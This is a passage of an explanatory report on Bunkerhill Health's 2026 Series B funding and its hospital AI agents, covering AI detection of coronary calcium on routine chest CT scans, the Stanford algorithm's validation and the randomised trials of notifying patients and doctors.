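# Bunkerhill Health's $25 million Series B and its AI agents for hospitals

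## The deal in brief and the terms needed to follow it

Bunkerhill Health is a San Francisco company whose software lets hospitals build AI agents that read patients' records and scans and then start the follow-up. In July 2026 it disclosed that it had raised $25 million by selling shares in a Series B round led by the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. The $55 million in the headlines is the total the company has raised since its founding in 2019, as Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Bunkerhill Health raises $55 million to put AI agents to work*. The company plans to use the new money to expand Carebricks, the platform hospitals use to build and run the agents.

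Startups usually sell shares to investors in stages. A seed round pays for a first product, a Series A follows once there are signs that customers want it, and a Series B, typically the third main sale, pays for growth. Bunkerhill raised $6.5 million in its seed round in 2023. Subtracting that and the $25 million Series B from the total leaves about $23.5 million for the Series A and anything else raised before the Series B.

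Bunkerhill argues that hospitals already hold data showing which patients need care but lack the staff to review it and act. *Care at the Speed of Ideas*, an essay by Felicis, one of the investors, lists the results: patients wait months for a specialist, critical findings get no follow-up, and people who qualify for a newly approved treatment never hear about it. In *Partnering with Bunkerhill Health*, Alfred Lin, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, argues that hospitals also lack the time and money to install AI tools one at a time, and that many tools therefore remain experiments.

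Everyone quoted so far has a stake in the company. Independent evidence for the claim exists in heart disease, where Bunkerhill began, and it suggests that a lack of staff is only part of the problem.

### Health systems, records and agents

Bunkerhill sells to health systems, organisations that each run several hospitals and clinics. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB), the customer whose use of the product is described in the most detail, handles over one million patient visits a year, according to Bunkerhill Health.

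A health system keeps its patient information in an electronic health record (EHR), a database of each patient's notes, results, orders and appointments. Nishith Khandwala, Bunkerhill's co-founder and chief executive, called the EHR a "system of record" in This Week Health's *Shrinking the Gap Between Idea and Reality with Nishith Khandwala* (2025), an interview that Bunkerhill sponsored. Doctors consult it to learn what has happened to a patient. Some of the data is structured, such as a blood result in its own field, and ordinary search tools can find it. Much of the rest is free text. Khandwala gave the example of a doctor who wants to find every past patient eligible for a newly approved liver drug. He said the search tool in Epic, a widely used EHR, covers only the structured data, so somebody has to read the rest.

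An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, including actions in other computer systems. Khandwala describes the pattern as clinical reasoning followed by an action. The action might be a text message to the patient, a note to the doctor, a referral order in the EHR or a form on an outside website such as a pharmacy's.

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has a chest scan after a car accident, and it shows heavy calcium in the arteries of her heart. An agent can follow up by checking her medication list and past appointments, applying the hospital's rule for such cases, and then messaging her or placing the referral. A program that only flags findings marks the scan, but a member of staff must still open her record, check whether she already takes a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug that reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke), work out which doctor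 is responsible for her and get in touch. If nobody has time, the flag stays on a list. A program that only drafts notes saves her doctor some typing, but the doctor must still read the note and act on it before the patient hears anything.

Most AI in healthcare has so far been used to draft notes, according to The Next Web's *Agentic AI is moving from drafting doctors' notes to routing their patients*. The article also points out a drawback of the move to agents that rank and route patients. Their work is close to decisions that carry medical liability, and it is unsettled who is responsible when the software puts a patient in the wrong place. The definition of an agent doesn't specify how much it may do before a person approves it. An agent might prepare a referral for a nurse to sign or send the referral itself, and the consequences of an error would be quite different in each case.

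The technology is new enough that specialists disagree about whether it is in clinical use yet. *Coronary artery calcium score* (Patel and Williams, 2026), a review by two University of Edinburgh researchers, outlines a chain of software for exactly the case above. One model would measure the calcium, another would draft the report for a radiologist to approve, and a third would search the record for current medication. A clinician would then be notified about any patient who needed attention. Patel and Williams wrote in April 2026 that such multi-step systems were not yet available for clinical use. Three months earlier, Bunkerhill Health had announced that more than 15 agents were live at UTMB and that their tasks included identifying cardiovascular risk. If the announcement is accurate, the review was already out of date on this point.

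### Coronary calcium and the scans that show it

Coronary artery calcium (CAC) is calcium deposited in the walls of the arteries that feed the heart muscle. It forms as part of atherosclerosis, the slow build-up of plaque in artery walls, and usually appears late in a plaque's development. Computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays, shows it as bright spots. The amount of calcium tracks the total amount of plaque, so more calcium means a higher risk of heart attack. But calcium is an indirect measure, and Patel and Williams note that it does not directly capture soft, uncalcified plaque, which includes some of the more dangerous kinds.

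The heart's motion can blur a scan, so a dedicated heart scan is gated, which means that electrodes record the heartbeat and the scanner times its images to it. A gated scan without injected dye is the reference standard for measuring coronary calcium. An ordinary chest CT, the kind a doctor orders for a cough, a suspected tumour or an injury, is non-gated. It also shows the heart, but motion can blur the calcium, and the dye that many such scans use can hide it.

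Patel and Williams cite a pooled analysis of 15 studies in which calcium measurements from non-gated scans, despite the blurring, had a correlation of 0.96 (out of a maximum of 1) with those from gated scans. That is very high, but non-gated scores could still run consistently low, because correlation shows only that the two measurements rise and fall together. The reviewers worry about people with very little calcium, for whom a small error can determine whether they are prescribed lifelong medication. They also warn that a chest CT with no visible calcium does not prove that the arteries are healthy.

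Calcium on a chest CT is often an incidental finding, meaning something medically relevant on a scan that a doctor ordered for another reason. Incidental findings come to light when a radiologist happens to notice and mention them. Opportunistic screening deliberately searches scans taken for other reasons for signs of undiagnosed disease. It needs no new appointment or extra radiation, and can be done as the radiologist reads a new scan or on years of stored scans.

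Patel and Williams put the number of American CT scans covering the chest in 2023 at about 24.5 million, excluding dedicated heart scans. Another 30 million scans of the abdomen and pelvis usually include the lower part of the heart. Across 94 studies with 89,006 patients, 52% of people with a non-gated chest CT had coronary calcium. Applying that rate to the 24.5 million chest scans gives more than 12 million a year that show calcium. This is a crude estimate of the opportunity, since some patients have several scans and many already know about their heart disease.

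Radiologists often leave coronary artery calcium out of their reports. *Artificial Intelligence in Coronary Artery Calcium Scoring Detection and Quantification* (Abdelrahman, Shiyovich and colleagues, 2024) describes one study in which 58% of patients had calcium on a chest CT, but the radiologist's report mentioned it in only 44% of those cases. About 32 of every 100 patients therefore had unreported calcium. In a second study, the figure was about 22. Patel and Williams cite a survey in which only 11% of British radiologists said they routinely reported calcium.

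These numbers support Bunkerhill's claim that hospitals hold warnings they don't use, but they fit its staffing explanation less well. A radiologist who doesn't report the calcium may be short of time, but may also consider it irrelevant on a scan for pneumonia. Software that reads every scan would help in either case. It cannot ensure that anyone treats the patient afterwards, and the staffing argument looks stronger there. Patel and Williams cite a study that ran an AI model on the lung-screening scans of 8,052 people, using data from the US Veterans Affairs health service. Among those with the most calcium, 30.6% were not taking any cholesterol-lowering drug.

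### The Agatston score

The standard measure of calcium buildup is the Agatston score, named after Arthur Agatston, whose 1990 paper introduced it. The score combines the area of each calcium deposit with its density. CT measures density in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000, and the method counts only readings of at least 130 as calcium.

On each slice of the scan, the reader or the software outlines every deposit in the coronary arteries, measures its area in square millimetres and finds its densest point. That peak sets a density factor:

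| Peak density (Hounsfield units) | Factor |
|---|---|
| 130–199 | 1 |
| 200–299 | 2 |
| 300–399 | 3 |
| 400 and above | 4 |

The score is the sum of area times factor for every deposit on every slice. A deposit that covers 10 square millimetres and peaks at 350 Hounsfield units has a factor of 3 and adds 30. If it extends into the next slice, where it covers 6 square millimetres and peaks at 250, its factor there is 2 and it adds another 12, for a total of 42.

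The factor moves in steps, which makes the score sensitive to image quality. If blur on a non-gated scan lowers the first peak from 350 to 290, the factor drops to 2 and the contribution falls from 30 to 20, although the artery is the same. Blur can also spread a deposit over a larger area and raise the score. Patel and Williams show a chest CT on which a machine learning model correctly found calcium in the right coronary artery but overstated its volume because of motion. The patient's total was 327.

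Doctors usually group scores as 0, 1–99, 100–399, and 400 and above, though the boundaries vary a little between publications. Abdelrahman and colleagues use 1–10, 11–100 and 101–400 for the middle groups. The American cholesterol guideline of March 2026 sets its upper boundaries at 300 and 1,000, so the patient with 327 falls just inside its "severe" group. A modest error from motion could have put the patient there.

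The table below lists the usual groups alongside that guideline's treatment advice. The advice for scores above zero comes from Guideline Central's pocket edition, *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026). LDL is low-density lipoprotein cholesterol, the form that statins mainly lower, measured in milligrams per decilitre of blood.

| Agatston score | What it implies about risk | Treatment under the 2026 guideline |
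|---|---|---|
| 0 | Very low rate of heart attacks over the next several years | A statin can often wait |
| 1–99 | Some plaque; risk above that of people with no calcium | Moderate-intensity statin; LDL down by 30–49%, to below 100 |
| 100–399 | Clearly raised risk, high enough for statins to show a benefit | LDL down by at least half, to below 70; from 300 upwards, below 55 is a reasonable goal |
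| 400 and above | Heavy plaque; risk similar to that of people already under treatment for heart disease | As for 300 upwards; from 1,000, below 55 becomes the recommended goal |

A score under 100 calls for the same treatment as a score of 100 to 299 if it is in the top quarter for the patient's age, sex and race. A score of zero doesn't always mean a statin can wait. The American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026) says it can justify delaying one in someone at low or intermediate risk who has no other cardiovascular conditions.

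The guideline recommends calcium scoring, a type of heart scan, selectively for men over 40 and women over 45 whose calculated ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke is borderline or intermediate, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC, AHA Release New Clinical Guideline For Managing Dyslipidemia* (2026). The new edition raised calcium scoring for these patients to level 1, its strongest recommendation.

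The guideline also covers people who never had a heart scan but whose calcium showed up on another CT, the situation Bunkerhill's heart algorithm addresses. Under the guideline, a moderate-intensity statin is reasonable for mild incidental calcium, and a high-intensity statin with an LDL goal below 70 is reasonable for moderate to severe calcium. According to Guideline Central, the finding can come from a radiologist's visual estimate or a validated AI algorithm. This advice is graded 2a, one step below the grade for treating a measured score of 100 or more.

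Incidental calcium usually doesn't call for drastic action. Under British guidance, as Patel and Williams summarise it, radiologists should grade the calcium by eye as mild, moderate or severe, and doctors should respond to any calcium by reviewing cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and other risk factors that can be changed. The finding doesn't justify further heart imaging in a patient without symptoms. Only the few patients who turn out to have had chest pain that nobody had connected with the heart need a cardiologist.

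## 2017 to 2021: a Stanford algorithm that hospitals did not adopt

In 2017 Nishith Khandwala was a computer science graduate student at Stanford, in a laboratory that built AI models for problems other people brought to it. Stanford's director of preventive cardiology told the lab about patients he treated after a first heart attack. Many had been to Stanford Hospital four or five years earlier, after a car accident or with pneumonia, and had a CT scan that plainly showed calcium in their coronary arteries, but nobody had acted on it. He asked whether an AI model could check every such scan and identify the patients who needed a cardiologist.

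Khandwala worked on the idea with a classmate, David Eng, and a group of Stanford doctors and researchers. In The Healthcare Theory Podcast's *AI's Biggest Bottleneck Isn't The Model*, he said that building the algorithm took more than six months and that Stanford's finance staff expected it to increase revenue. But hospitals "more or less shooed them away", according to Garfinkle. After two years the idea had not reached a single patient, according to Felicis, and Khandwala told This Week Health that he was ready to leave healthcare for a job at a company like Facebook.

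In 2020, his father had a heart attack but recovered. A cardiologist told the family that an earlier scan had shown the risk and that doctors could probably have caught it sooner. Bunkerhill was already operating by then, though Felicis calls this experience the reason the company exists. It may explain why the founders carried on.

Published founding dates for Bunkerhill range from 2018 to 2021. Fierce Healthcare's *Health systems are exploring AI-powered cardiac risk screening* and the investor Sequoia's profile page, *Bunkerhill Health*, give 2018, while Garfinkle gives 2019. Y Combinator, the startup programme that backed the company early on, gives 2021 in its profile, *Bunkerhill Health*. That date is too late, because the same profile puts the company in the programme's winter 2019 batch. The University of Kentucky (2021) also announced agreements with Bunkerhill in February 2021 after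 18 months of negotiation, which must have begun around August 2019. The best-supported year is 2019, the first year with dated evidence of the company, though the founders probably started work in 2018, since startups apply to Y Combinator before a batch begins.

Bunkerhill is named after the hospital in *Pure Genius*, a short-lived television drama in which doctors treated patients in the afternoon using that morning's research.

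### How the algorithm worked

*Automated coronary calcium scoring using deep learning with multicenter external validation* (Eng, Chute and colleagues, 2021) described two models. One scored calcium on gated heart scans. The other, which the cardiologist's idea depended on, estimated calcium from non-gated chest CTs taken without injected dye. Khandwala was one of the paper's 24 authors, and the paper credits the experiments to Eng, Christopher Chute and the radiologist Bhavik Patel.

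Both models take a scan as a stack of cross-sections, each 5 millimetres thick and 512 by 512 pixels. A convolutional neural network, a type of model that detects visual patterns, processes the slices one at a time. For every pixel, it estimates the probability that the pixel shows coronary calcium. It also estimates which artery the pixel belongs to, giving four probabilities that add up to 1: one each for the left main artery, its two large branches and the right coronary artery. One network does both jobs because both depend on anatomy. Calcium in the aorta or on a heart valve can look as bright as coronary calcium but doesn't count towards the score.

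The software then applies fixed rules to convert the pixels into a score. It keeps every pixel with a calcium probability above 0.5, joins touching pixels into deposits, and assigns each deposit to the artery indicated by most of its pixels. It then calculates the Agatston score from the deposits.

The researchers added another stage for non-gated scans, which include ordinary chest CTs. The software records four numbers for each slice: the total area marked as calcium, the peak density, the area weighted by density, and the number of deposits. It takes the five slices with the largest marked areas and feeds their 20 numbers into a set of decision trees, a simpler kind of model. The trees don't produce an exact score, but place the patient in one of five risk groups by score: 0, 1–10, 11–100, 101–400 or above 400.

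The extra stage was meant to correct for the poorer images. Non-gated scans are blurred by heart motion, and their thick slices can hide small deposits because each pixel averages everything within the depth of the slice. Suppose a deposit is 1 millimetre thick and measures 400 Hounsfield units, and the tissue around it measures 40. The Agatston cut-off for calcium is 130, so the deposit would count in a 2.5-millimetre slice, where the average is 184, but would add nothing to the score in a 5-millimetre slice, where the average is 112.

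Heart scans often use slices 2 to 3 millimetres thick, while routine chest scans typically use 5-millimetre slices. Chest scans also spread the same number of pixels over a wider area, and scanners usually process them to be less sharp. But slice thickness can't fully explain the weaker results on chest scans, because the gated model in this study also worked from 5-millimetre slices.

### Training against a better scan

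The researchers started with a network that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. A radiologist provided examples by outlining the calcium in the four arteries, slice by slice. Training began with slices that contained calcium. After each round, the researchers added calcium-free slices in which the network had wrongly detected calcium, so that it would learn what to ignore.

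The team trained the gated model on 708 scans from Stanford. For the non-gated model, it needed people who had had both a chest CT and a gated heart scan, and found them at Stanford and in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), an American heart disease study. The paper gives three sizes for the non-gated training set. Its breakdown by source lists 151 scans from Stanford and 163 from MESA, or 314. The abstract gives 341, probably because someone swapped two digits, and the methods section gives 447, which includes the scans set aside for tuning and testing.

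Earlier deep learning models for non-gated scans had used human markings on those same scans as the correct answer. Eng and colleagues instead used the score from the patient's gated scan. An experiment on 46 people from MESA who had both scans on the same day showed how much this mattered. Without the decision trees, the model found 88% of the people with a score of at least 100 when judged against a radiologist's markings on the chest scans, but 33% when judged against the gated scores.

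These percentages represent small numbers of people. Based on the radiologist's markings, 8 people scored 100 or above, compared with 21 on the gated scans. Even an expert outlining the calcium on a chest CT therefore missed most of the people who had reached the level at which guidelines recommended a statin. A high correlation between the two kinds of scan, like the 0.96 in the pooled analysis that Patel and Williams cite, doesn't prevent this. With the decision trees added, the model found 15 of the 21.

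### What the validation found

On gated scans, the software's scores agreed closely with manual ones. In a test on 79 past patients, the two differed by about 3 points on average, although differences for individual patients could exceed 80 points in either direction. When patients were sorted into five risk groups, Cohen's kappa was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The team then tried the model on 55 new patients over five days in September 2018 and compared it with three technologists, with kappa between 0.83 and 0.86. The software took 3.5 seconds per scan, compared with 261 seconds for manual scoring.

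The researchers put the non-gated model through a harder test, using scans held back from Stanford and MESA as well as 303 scans from four outside organisations: a university-affiliated health system (site 1), Latin America's largest diagnostic radiology company (site 2) and two major academic centres (sites 3 and 4). Each patient also had a gated scan from within a year, which provided the reference score. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients at or above the threshold whom the model identified, and positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its positive results that were correct.

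| Test set | Scans | Sensitivity, score ≥ 1 | PPV, score ≥ 1 | Sensitivity, score ≥ 100 | PPV, score ≥ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 42 | 100% | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| MESA | 46 | 85% | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| Site 1 | 22 | 94% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Site 2 | 75 | 92% | 96% | 91% | 91% |
| Site 3 | 71 | 93% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| Site 4 | 135 | 82% | 93% | 74% | 88% |

The model was usually right when it reported a score of 100 or more, but it was less reliable at finding all the patients above that threshold. At site 4, the largest, it missed 13 of 50. The model is still a large gain over doing nothing for a programme that looks for patients nobody else is checking. However, a negative result would be weak grounds for reassuring a patient.

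The PPV figures may also overstate how accurate the model's alarms would be in routine use. PPV falls when a condition is rarer, and everyone in these test sets had also had a dedicated heart scan. About 40% of the patients at the outside sites had scores of 100 or more. If that share is lower among people scanned for pneumonia or injuries, a higher proportion of the model's alarms would be false.

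The paper discloses that Eng and Khandwala were Bunkerhill employees when it appeared, that two other authors held shares in the company, and that Bunkerhill helped arrange the tests at the four outside sites. It also acknowledges that the study did not link the automated scores to what later happened to patients.

Zeleznik and colleagues (2021), in *Deep convolutional neural networks to predict cardiovascular risk from computed tomography*, had already evaluated a rival system on 20,084 people and found that its scores strongly predicted heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. Eng and colleagues objected that the rival's accuracy had been measured against human markings, including on non-gated scans, but their own study was smaller. They also released their labelled scans for other researchers. By November 2025, a team at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham had tested its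 own model on 491 chest CTs from five hospitals, according to Applied Radiology's *AI Tool Demonstrates High Accuracy for Coronary Calcium Scoring* (2025). Stanford's 2021 algorithm gave Bunkerhill a starting point, though its results don't describe the version that the FDA later cleared. Calcium scoring alone was unlikely to set the company apart for long.

### A consortium instead of a single product

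Khandwala told This Week Health that he and Eng chose not to build a company around their one algorithm because researchers in other laboratories had also built algorithms that worked but that nobody used. Bunkerhill's first business was to take such algorithms from the laboratory to the hospital. According to the University of Kentucky's announcement, the company did not develop algorithms itself.

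Bunkerhill organised a consortium of academic medical centres, including Stanford, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Emory University. A researcher with a promising algorithm could invite other members to test it on their patients' scans, and each could accept or refuse. Hospitals serve different populations and use different scanners, so a model that works at one may fail at another. In the calcium study, the sites ran the tests without sharing patient data with one another. After validation, the company prepared the FDA application, sold the cleared product to health systems and installed it. The institution that invented the algorithm received a share of the revenue.

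The consortium mainly saved its members legal work. Khandwala said that when he tried as a student to test an algorithm with a few other institutions, the data-sharing agreements took more than a year, and a second project would have meant starting again. Consortium members signed standing agreements that also covered later projects. According to the company's recruitment page, Wellfound's *Bunkerhill Health careers*, a new project took weeks to set up, compared with a year or more outside the consortium. Kentucky still needed those 18 months to settle a study agreement and a data-sharing agreement, but a hospital had to go through that process only once.

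Khandwala also argued that the consortium filtered out weak ideas, because a project went ahead only if its inventor cared enough to lead the validation and other centres agreed to help. That is a reasonable test of scientific interest but a poorer guide to whether a hospital will find the money and staff to use the result. The founders had run into that problem with their own algorithm.

### Why an accurate algorithm could go unused

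Felicis blames the hospitals' procedures: IT reviews, technical integration, compliance approvals and a queue of other priorities. Khandwala said on the podcast that connecting software to a hospital's systems, winning over department heads and changing how staff work takes much the same effort whether the software does one job or many. For a single algorithm, he said, the effort often exceeded the benefit, and a hospital that turned it down was being sensible. Missed heart risk was also important but not urgent, and hospitals spend their limited IT time on problems that are both.

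A calcium detector would also have created work for hospitals. Khandwala gave Fierce Healthcare the example of a large health system that runs the software on more than 100,000 scans and finds 9,000 patients at risk. Staff would then have to follow up with all of them. Until 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had no payment model for this kind of screening. Khandwala has called money the least of the obstacles, but he also told Fierce Healthcare that some form of reimbursement helps hospitals take a risk on something new.

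The evidence was also still thin when hospitals were saying no, a reason the founders' account gives less weight. Stanford's licensing page for the invention, *Automated coronary artery calcification (CAC) scoring*, describes an early-stage algorithm trained on Stanford data and not yet externally validated. The paper reporting that validation appeared in June 2021, at least a year after the heart attack and well after the two years of refusals. Until then, a hospital elsewhere had little published evidence that the model would work on its own scans. Eng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which finding coronary calcium appeared to lead people to eat better, exercise more and start preventive treatment. The NOTIFY-1 trial later took up the separate question of whether a message about calcium that software had found on a routine scan would change treatment.

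UCSF put the algorithm into routine use soon after the paper came out, so Lin overstates the case in writing that it reached publication and then "went nowhere". In *Automated AI Coronary Artery Calcium Scoring is Live*, Mongan and Kallianos announced that UCSF was the first medical centre to do this, and that it was using the algorithm on all its chest CTs done without injected dye. Both had co-authored the study and tested the model on UCSF's own scans, and Bunkerhill ran the software on its cloud servers. UCSF therefore already had local evidence, two doctors who knew the model well and a company to handle the computing. Other hospitals would have had to find most of these for themselves, and again for every new algorithm they installed.

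## 2022 to 2026: trials of telling patients and doctors about calcium on their scans

By 2021 the Stanford algorithm could find most patients with heavy calcium on an ordinary chest CT. It was less clear whether finding them would help, because a doctor can ignore a message about an old scan and a patient can leave a prescription unfilled. Stanford researchers tested this in a series of randomised trials. Only some patients and doctors, chosen at random, received a message about the calcium, so any later difference in treatment between the groups probably came from the message.

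### Whether a message changes treatment

The first of these trials, NOTIFY-1, appeared in the journal *Circulation* in February 2023. The researchers started with 2,113 Stanford patients who had a non-gated chest CT between 2014 and 2019. None had a previous statin prescription or known atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (ASCVD), the heart attacks, strokes and narrowed arteries that plaque causes. The algorithm flagged calcium in 424 of them, or 20%. After a review of their medical records and further exclusions, 194 remained, and a radiologist confirmed the calcium in 173. The researchers assigned 86 of these to notification and 87 to usual care. In the notification group, patients and their primary care doctors received a message with a picture of the patient's calcium and the guideline advice on statins.

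Within six months, doctors had prescribed a statin to 44 of the 86 notified patients (51.2%) and to 6 of the 87 who received usual care (6.9%). The gap of 44 percentage points, or about one extra prescription for every 2.3 notifications, is large for a single message. The calcium had been visible on stored scans, in many cases for years, but hardly anyone acted on it without a prompt. Notified patients also had lower LDL cholesterol afterward, according to Patel and Williams, which suggests that many of them took the pills.

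The trial tested the algorithm together with human review. Someone had to check the records of the 424 flagged patients, which left 194 findings for the radiologist, who rejected 21 of them (11%). A hospital that sent messages straight from the software's output would make more errors and message more people who should not be contacted. The trial was also small and took place in the health system where the algorithm originated. Bunkerhill's founders, Eng and Khandwala, are among the ten authors listed in the citation on Syfrah, a clinical trial directory.

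Notification also led to more testing for coronary disease. Doctors tested 13 of the notified patients (15.1%) and 2 of the others (2.3%), or about one extra test for every eight notifications. Most of the extra tests were stress tests, which check how the heart copes with exertion. Patel and Williams report no increase in invasive angiography, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the coronary arteries. Notified patients made more visits to their primary care doctors but no more visits to cardiologists.

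NOTIFY-1 used scans that were years old, but Stanford's next trial, NOTIFY-PICTURE, sent messages soon after the scan. *Effects of Real-Time Notification of AI-Detected Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium* (Dudum, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial in *Circulation* in November 2025, with Eng and Khandwala again as co-authors. *Picture of Incidental Calcium To Understand Risk Estimate (PICTURE) Trial*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, describes the design. The trial enrolled 202 patients not taking a cholesterol-lowering drug, including some who already had ASCVD. A message went first to the patient's cardiologist or, if there was none, to the primary care doctor. Two weeks later the patient received one too, with a picture of the calcium.

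That delay gave doctors time to look at the finding before a worried patient called. The comparison was also fair, because radiologists could still mention calcium in the usual-care group's reports. The American College of Cardiology's *NOTIFY-PICTURE Trial*, a short introduction to an interview with Dudum, sets out the question but gives no figure for the effect on prescriptions. Patel and Williams write that the trial will assess cardiovascular events over ten years. With about 100 patients in each group, it is too small to settle whether notification affects those events. If 20 people in one group and 15 in the other had a heart attack or stroke, chance could easily explain the difference.

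A third Stanford trial, NOTIFY-ASCVD, enrolled 233 patients who already had ASCVD but were not on cholesterol-lowering treatment. Guidelines advise treating these patients, whose disease is already known, so the message mainly draws attention to the missing treatment. The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2026, according to Tundra Space's *Notification of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium in Patients With Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, and its results do not appear to have come out yet.

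### A second hospital and a rival algorithm

AI INFORM, a trial at Mass General Brigham in Boston, provides better evidence that the effect extends beyond Stanford. It used software from Nanox, a Bunkerhill competitor that also helped fund the trial. The researchers presented results for 660 patients at a cardiac CT conference in July 2026, on a poster that Nanox has published. Patients were 40 to 75 years old, had calcium on a chest CT from the previous three years and had no known coronary disease. Most were not on cholesterol-lowering treatment, and the few who were still had LDL above 100. Only the doctors received notifications, by email and EHR alert.

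| | NOTIFY-1 | AI INFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 173 | 660 |
| Who received the message | Patient and primary care doctor | Doctor only |
| Treatment outcome | New statin prescription | Any cholesterol-lowering drug started or increased |
| At 6 months, notified vs usual care | 51.2% vs 6.9% | 42.5% vs 10.1% |
| At 12 months, notified vs usual care | Not measured | 62.7% vs 19.1% |
| Heart tests, notified vs usual care | 15.1% vs 2.3% | 16.6% vs 16.9% (non-invasive imaging) |

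After a year, the gap between the two groups in AI INFORM was about 44 points, the same as in NOTIFY-1 after six months. The poster's chart starts at about 7% in both groups before anyone sent a message, so the totals may include patients who were already on treatment. This would barely change the gap, since the two starting figures were nearly equal.

LDL fell by an average of 17 milligrams per decilitre in the notified group and by 4 in the other. Ron Blankstein, a cardiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital and one of the investigators, told Hall (2026, *Assessing the Impact of AI Detection of Coronary Plaque on Chest CT*) that this showed patients were taking the drugs. The size of the fall suggests that they took them imperfectly or at low doses. If the additional 13-point fall came entirely from the extra 44% of patients who received treatment, their LDL fell by an average of about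 30 points, or a quarter of the starting level. That is less than the 30% reduction that the 2026 guideline recommends even in mild cases.

Heart testing did not rise in AI INFORM. Patients may have had less reason to ask for a test because they never received a picture of their own arteries. They may also have been less worried because they had less calcium, with a median score of 46 and 64% of patients in the lowest category. Testing was also common at the Boston hospital with or without a message. The comparison gives hospitals a reason to consider informing the doctor first, but it can't show that this prevents unnecessary tests, because the two trials differed in too many other ways.

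In AI INFORM, nine patients in the notified group died within the year, compared with two in the usual-care group, a difference that would arise by chance less than 4% of the time (p = 0.035). Four of the nine deaths and one of the two were cardiovascular. Chance is still the most likely explanation. The researchers compared more than a dozen outcomes, so one such result is not surprising, and there is no obvious way an email about calcium would cause deaths from other diseases. But 11 deaths are too few to rule anything out, and the full trial should check the finding. That trial continues at several centres, and MedPath, another trial directory, gives its target as 1,500 patients.

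NOTIFY-1 and AI INFORM are strong evidence that notification changes prescribing. The effects were similar in size even though the trials used different algorithms, health systems and ways of delivering the message. However, cardiologists led both projects at academic centres, and a community hospital with fewer staff may get a weaker response.

### Whether more statins mean fewer heart attacks

Part of the argument that prescriptions prevent illness is that patients with calcium on their scans are at higher risk. Patel and Williams cite a pooled analysis of 51,582 people who had chest CTs and were followed for an average of just over four years. Those with calcium were 2.6 times as likely as those without to have a major cardiovascular event, and about twice as likely to die of any cause. In July 2026 Verghese and colleagues compared non-gated scans with gated ones and concluded that the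 non-gated scans could reliably sort patients by risk, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

Trials have shown that statins prevent heart attacks and strokes, so it is reasonable to expect that they do so in people whose calcium happened to show up on a chest scan, but direct evidence is weaker. Maron (2023), in slides on the NOTIFY programme he leads at Stanford, used a registry of 13,644 people at the Walter Reed military hospital with a median follow-up of 9.4 years. Among those with high calcium scores, the ones on statins had fewer cardiovascular events. But nobody assigned them to take or refuse a statin, and people who take a preventive drug for years may also exercise more and see their doctors more often, which could account for some of the benefit.

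Studies that start with heart attack patients and look back at their earlier scans can also mislead. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Age-Dependent Efficacy of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium on Pre-CAG Chest CT*, examined 231 patients at a Beijing hospital who had a first heart attack and a chest CT from the year before their angiography. Calcium was visible in 216 of them, or 93.5%, which resembles the Stanford cardiologist's account of patients whose old scans had shown the danger. In the wider group the researchers studied, 72% had the chest CT within a month of angiography. A statin prescribed then would have had little time to work, and some of the scans may have been taken during the same illness. The study also leaves out everyone who had calcium and never had a heart attack. At the same hospital, more than half of outpatients aged 60 and over without known cardiovascular disease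 had calcium on their chest CTs.

Researchers presented the results of CorCal Outcomes, the most recent large trial on calcium and statin decisions, on 31 August 2026 at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in Munich. The trial enrolled 5,772 patients of the Utah-based health system Intermountain Health. Their average age was 64, and they had no known ASCVD, diabetes or previous statin treatment. Researchers used a dedicated calcium scan to decide which patients in one half of the group should be advised to take a statin. For the other half, they used the pooled cohort equations, a calculator that estimates risk from factors such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking.

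After 4.2 years, 2.7% of the patients in each group had died, had a heart attack or stroke, or needed a procedure to reopen an artery, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2026). The trial aimed to show that calcium-based decisions were non-inferior, meaning not worse than calculator-based decisions by more than a set margin. It failed to show this because there were too few events, about 156 in all, to give a precise estimate. Calcium-based decisions could have led to anywhere from 29% fewer events to 38% more.

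The calculator led to a statin recommendation more than three times as often as the calcium scan did. But 62% of people with a recommendation based on calcium kept to their medication, compared with 23% of those whose recommendation came from the calculator. If calcium scans led to a recommendation for 10 people in every 100, and the calculator for 30, about 6 people in the first group and 7 in the second would be taking a statin. With such similar numbers on treatment, one would expect similar event rates. Joseph Muhlestein, who led the trial, said the adherence figures could help in planning a larger one.

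Both groups in CorCal Outcomes had their heart risk assessed and received advice based on it, so the trial did not test the comparison that matters for opportunistic screening. When nobody is told about calcium on a chest CT, the patient's heart risk often isn't assessed at all, as in the usual-care group of NOTIFY-1. CorCal's calcium scans were also gated, and its participants had agreed in advance to have their hearts checked, unlike people scanned for pneumonia.

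A dedicated scan can also reduce drug use, because a score of zero may lead a doctor to hold back a statin that the calculator would have recommended. In ROBINSCA, a Dutch trial with 43,447 participants, calcium scanning led to a recommendation for preventive drugs in 30.7% of men, compared with 43.2% under standard risk assessment, according to *Coronary atherosclerosis screening in asymptomatic adults using coronary artery calcium*, a 2025 systematic review. For women the figures were 16.8% and 26.7%. A notification programme that searches old chest CTs contacts only people who have calcium, so it can add treatment but cannot produce the reduction in drug use that supporters of dedicated scans cite.

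Even so, CorCal Outcomes raises doubts about how much opportunistic screening adds. If calcium scans and an ordinary risk calculation lead to similar outcomes, a hospital might get much of the benefit without imaging software by reminding doctors to do the calculation. The adherence figures are the best counter-argument, since a picture of their own arteries may persuade people more than a percentage does.

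### The guideline and the trials under way

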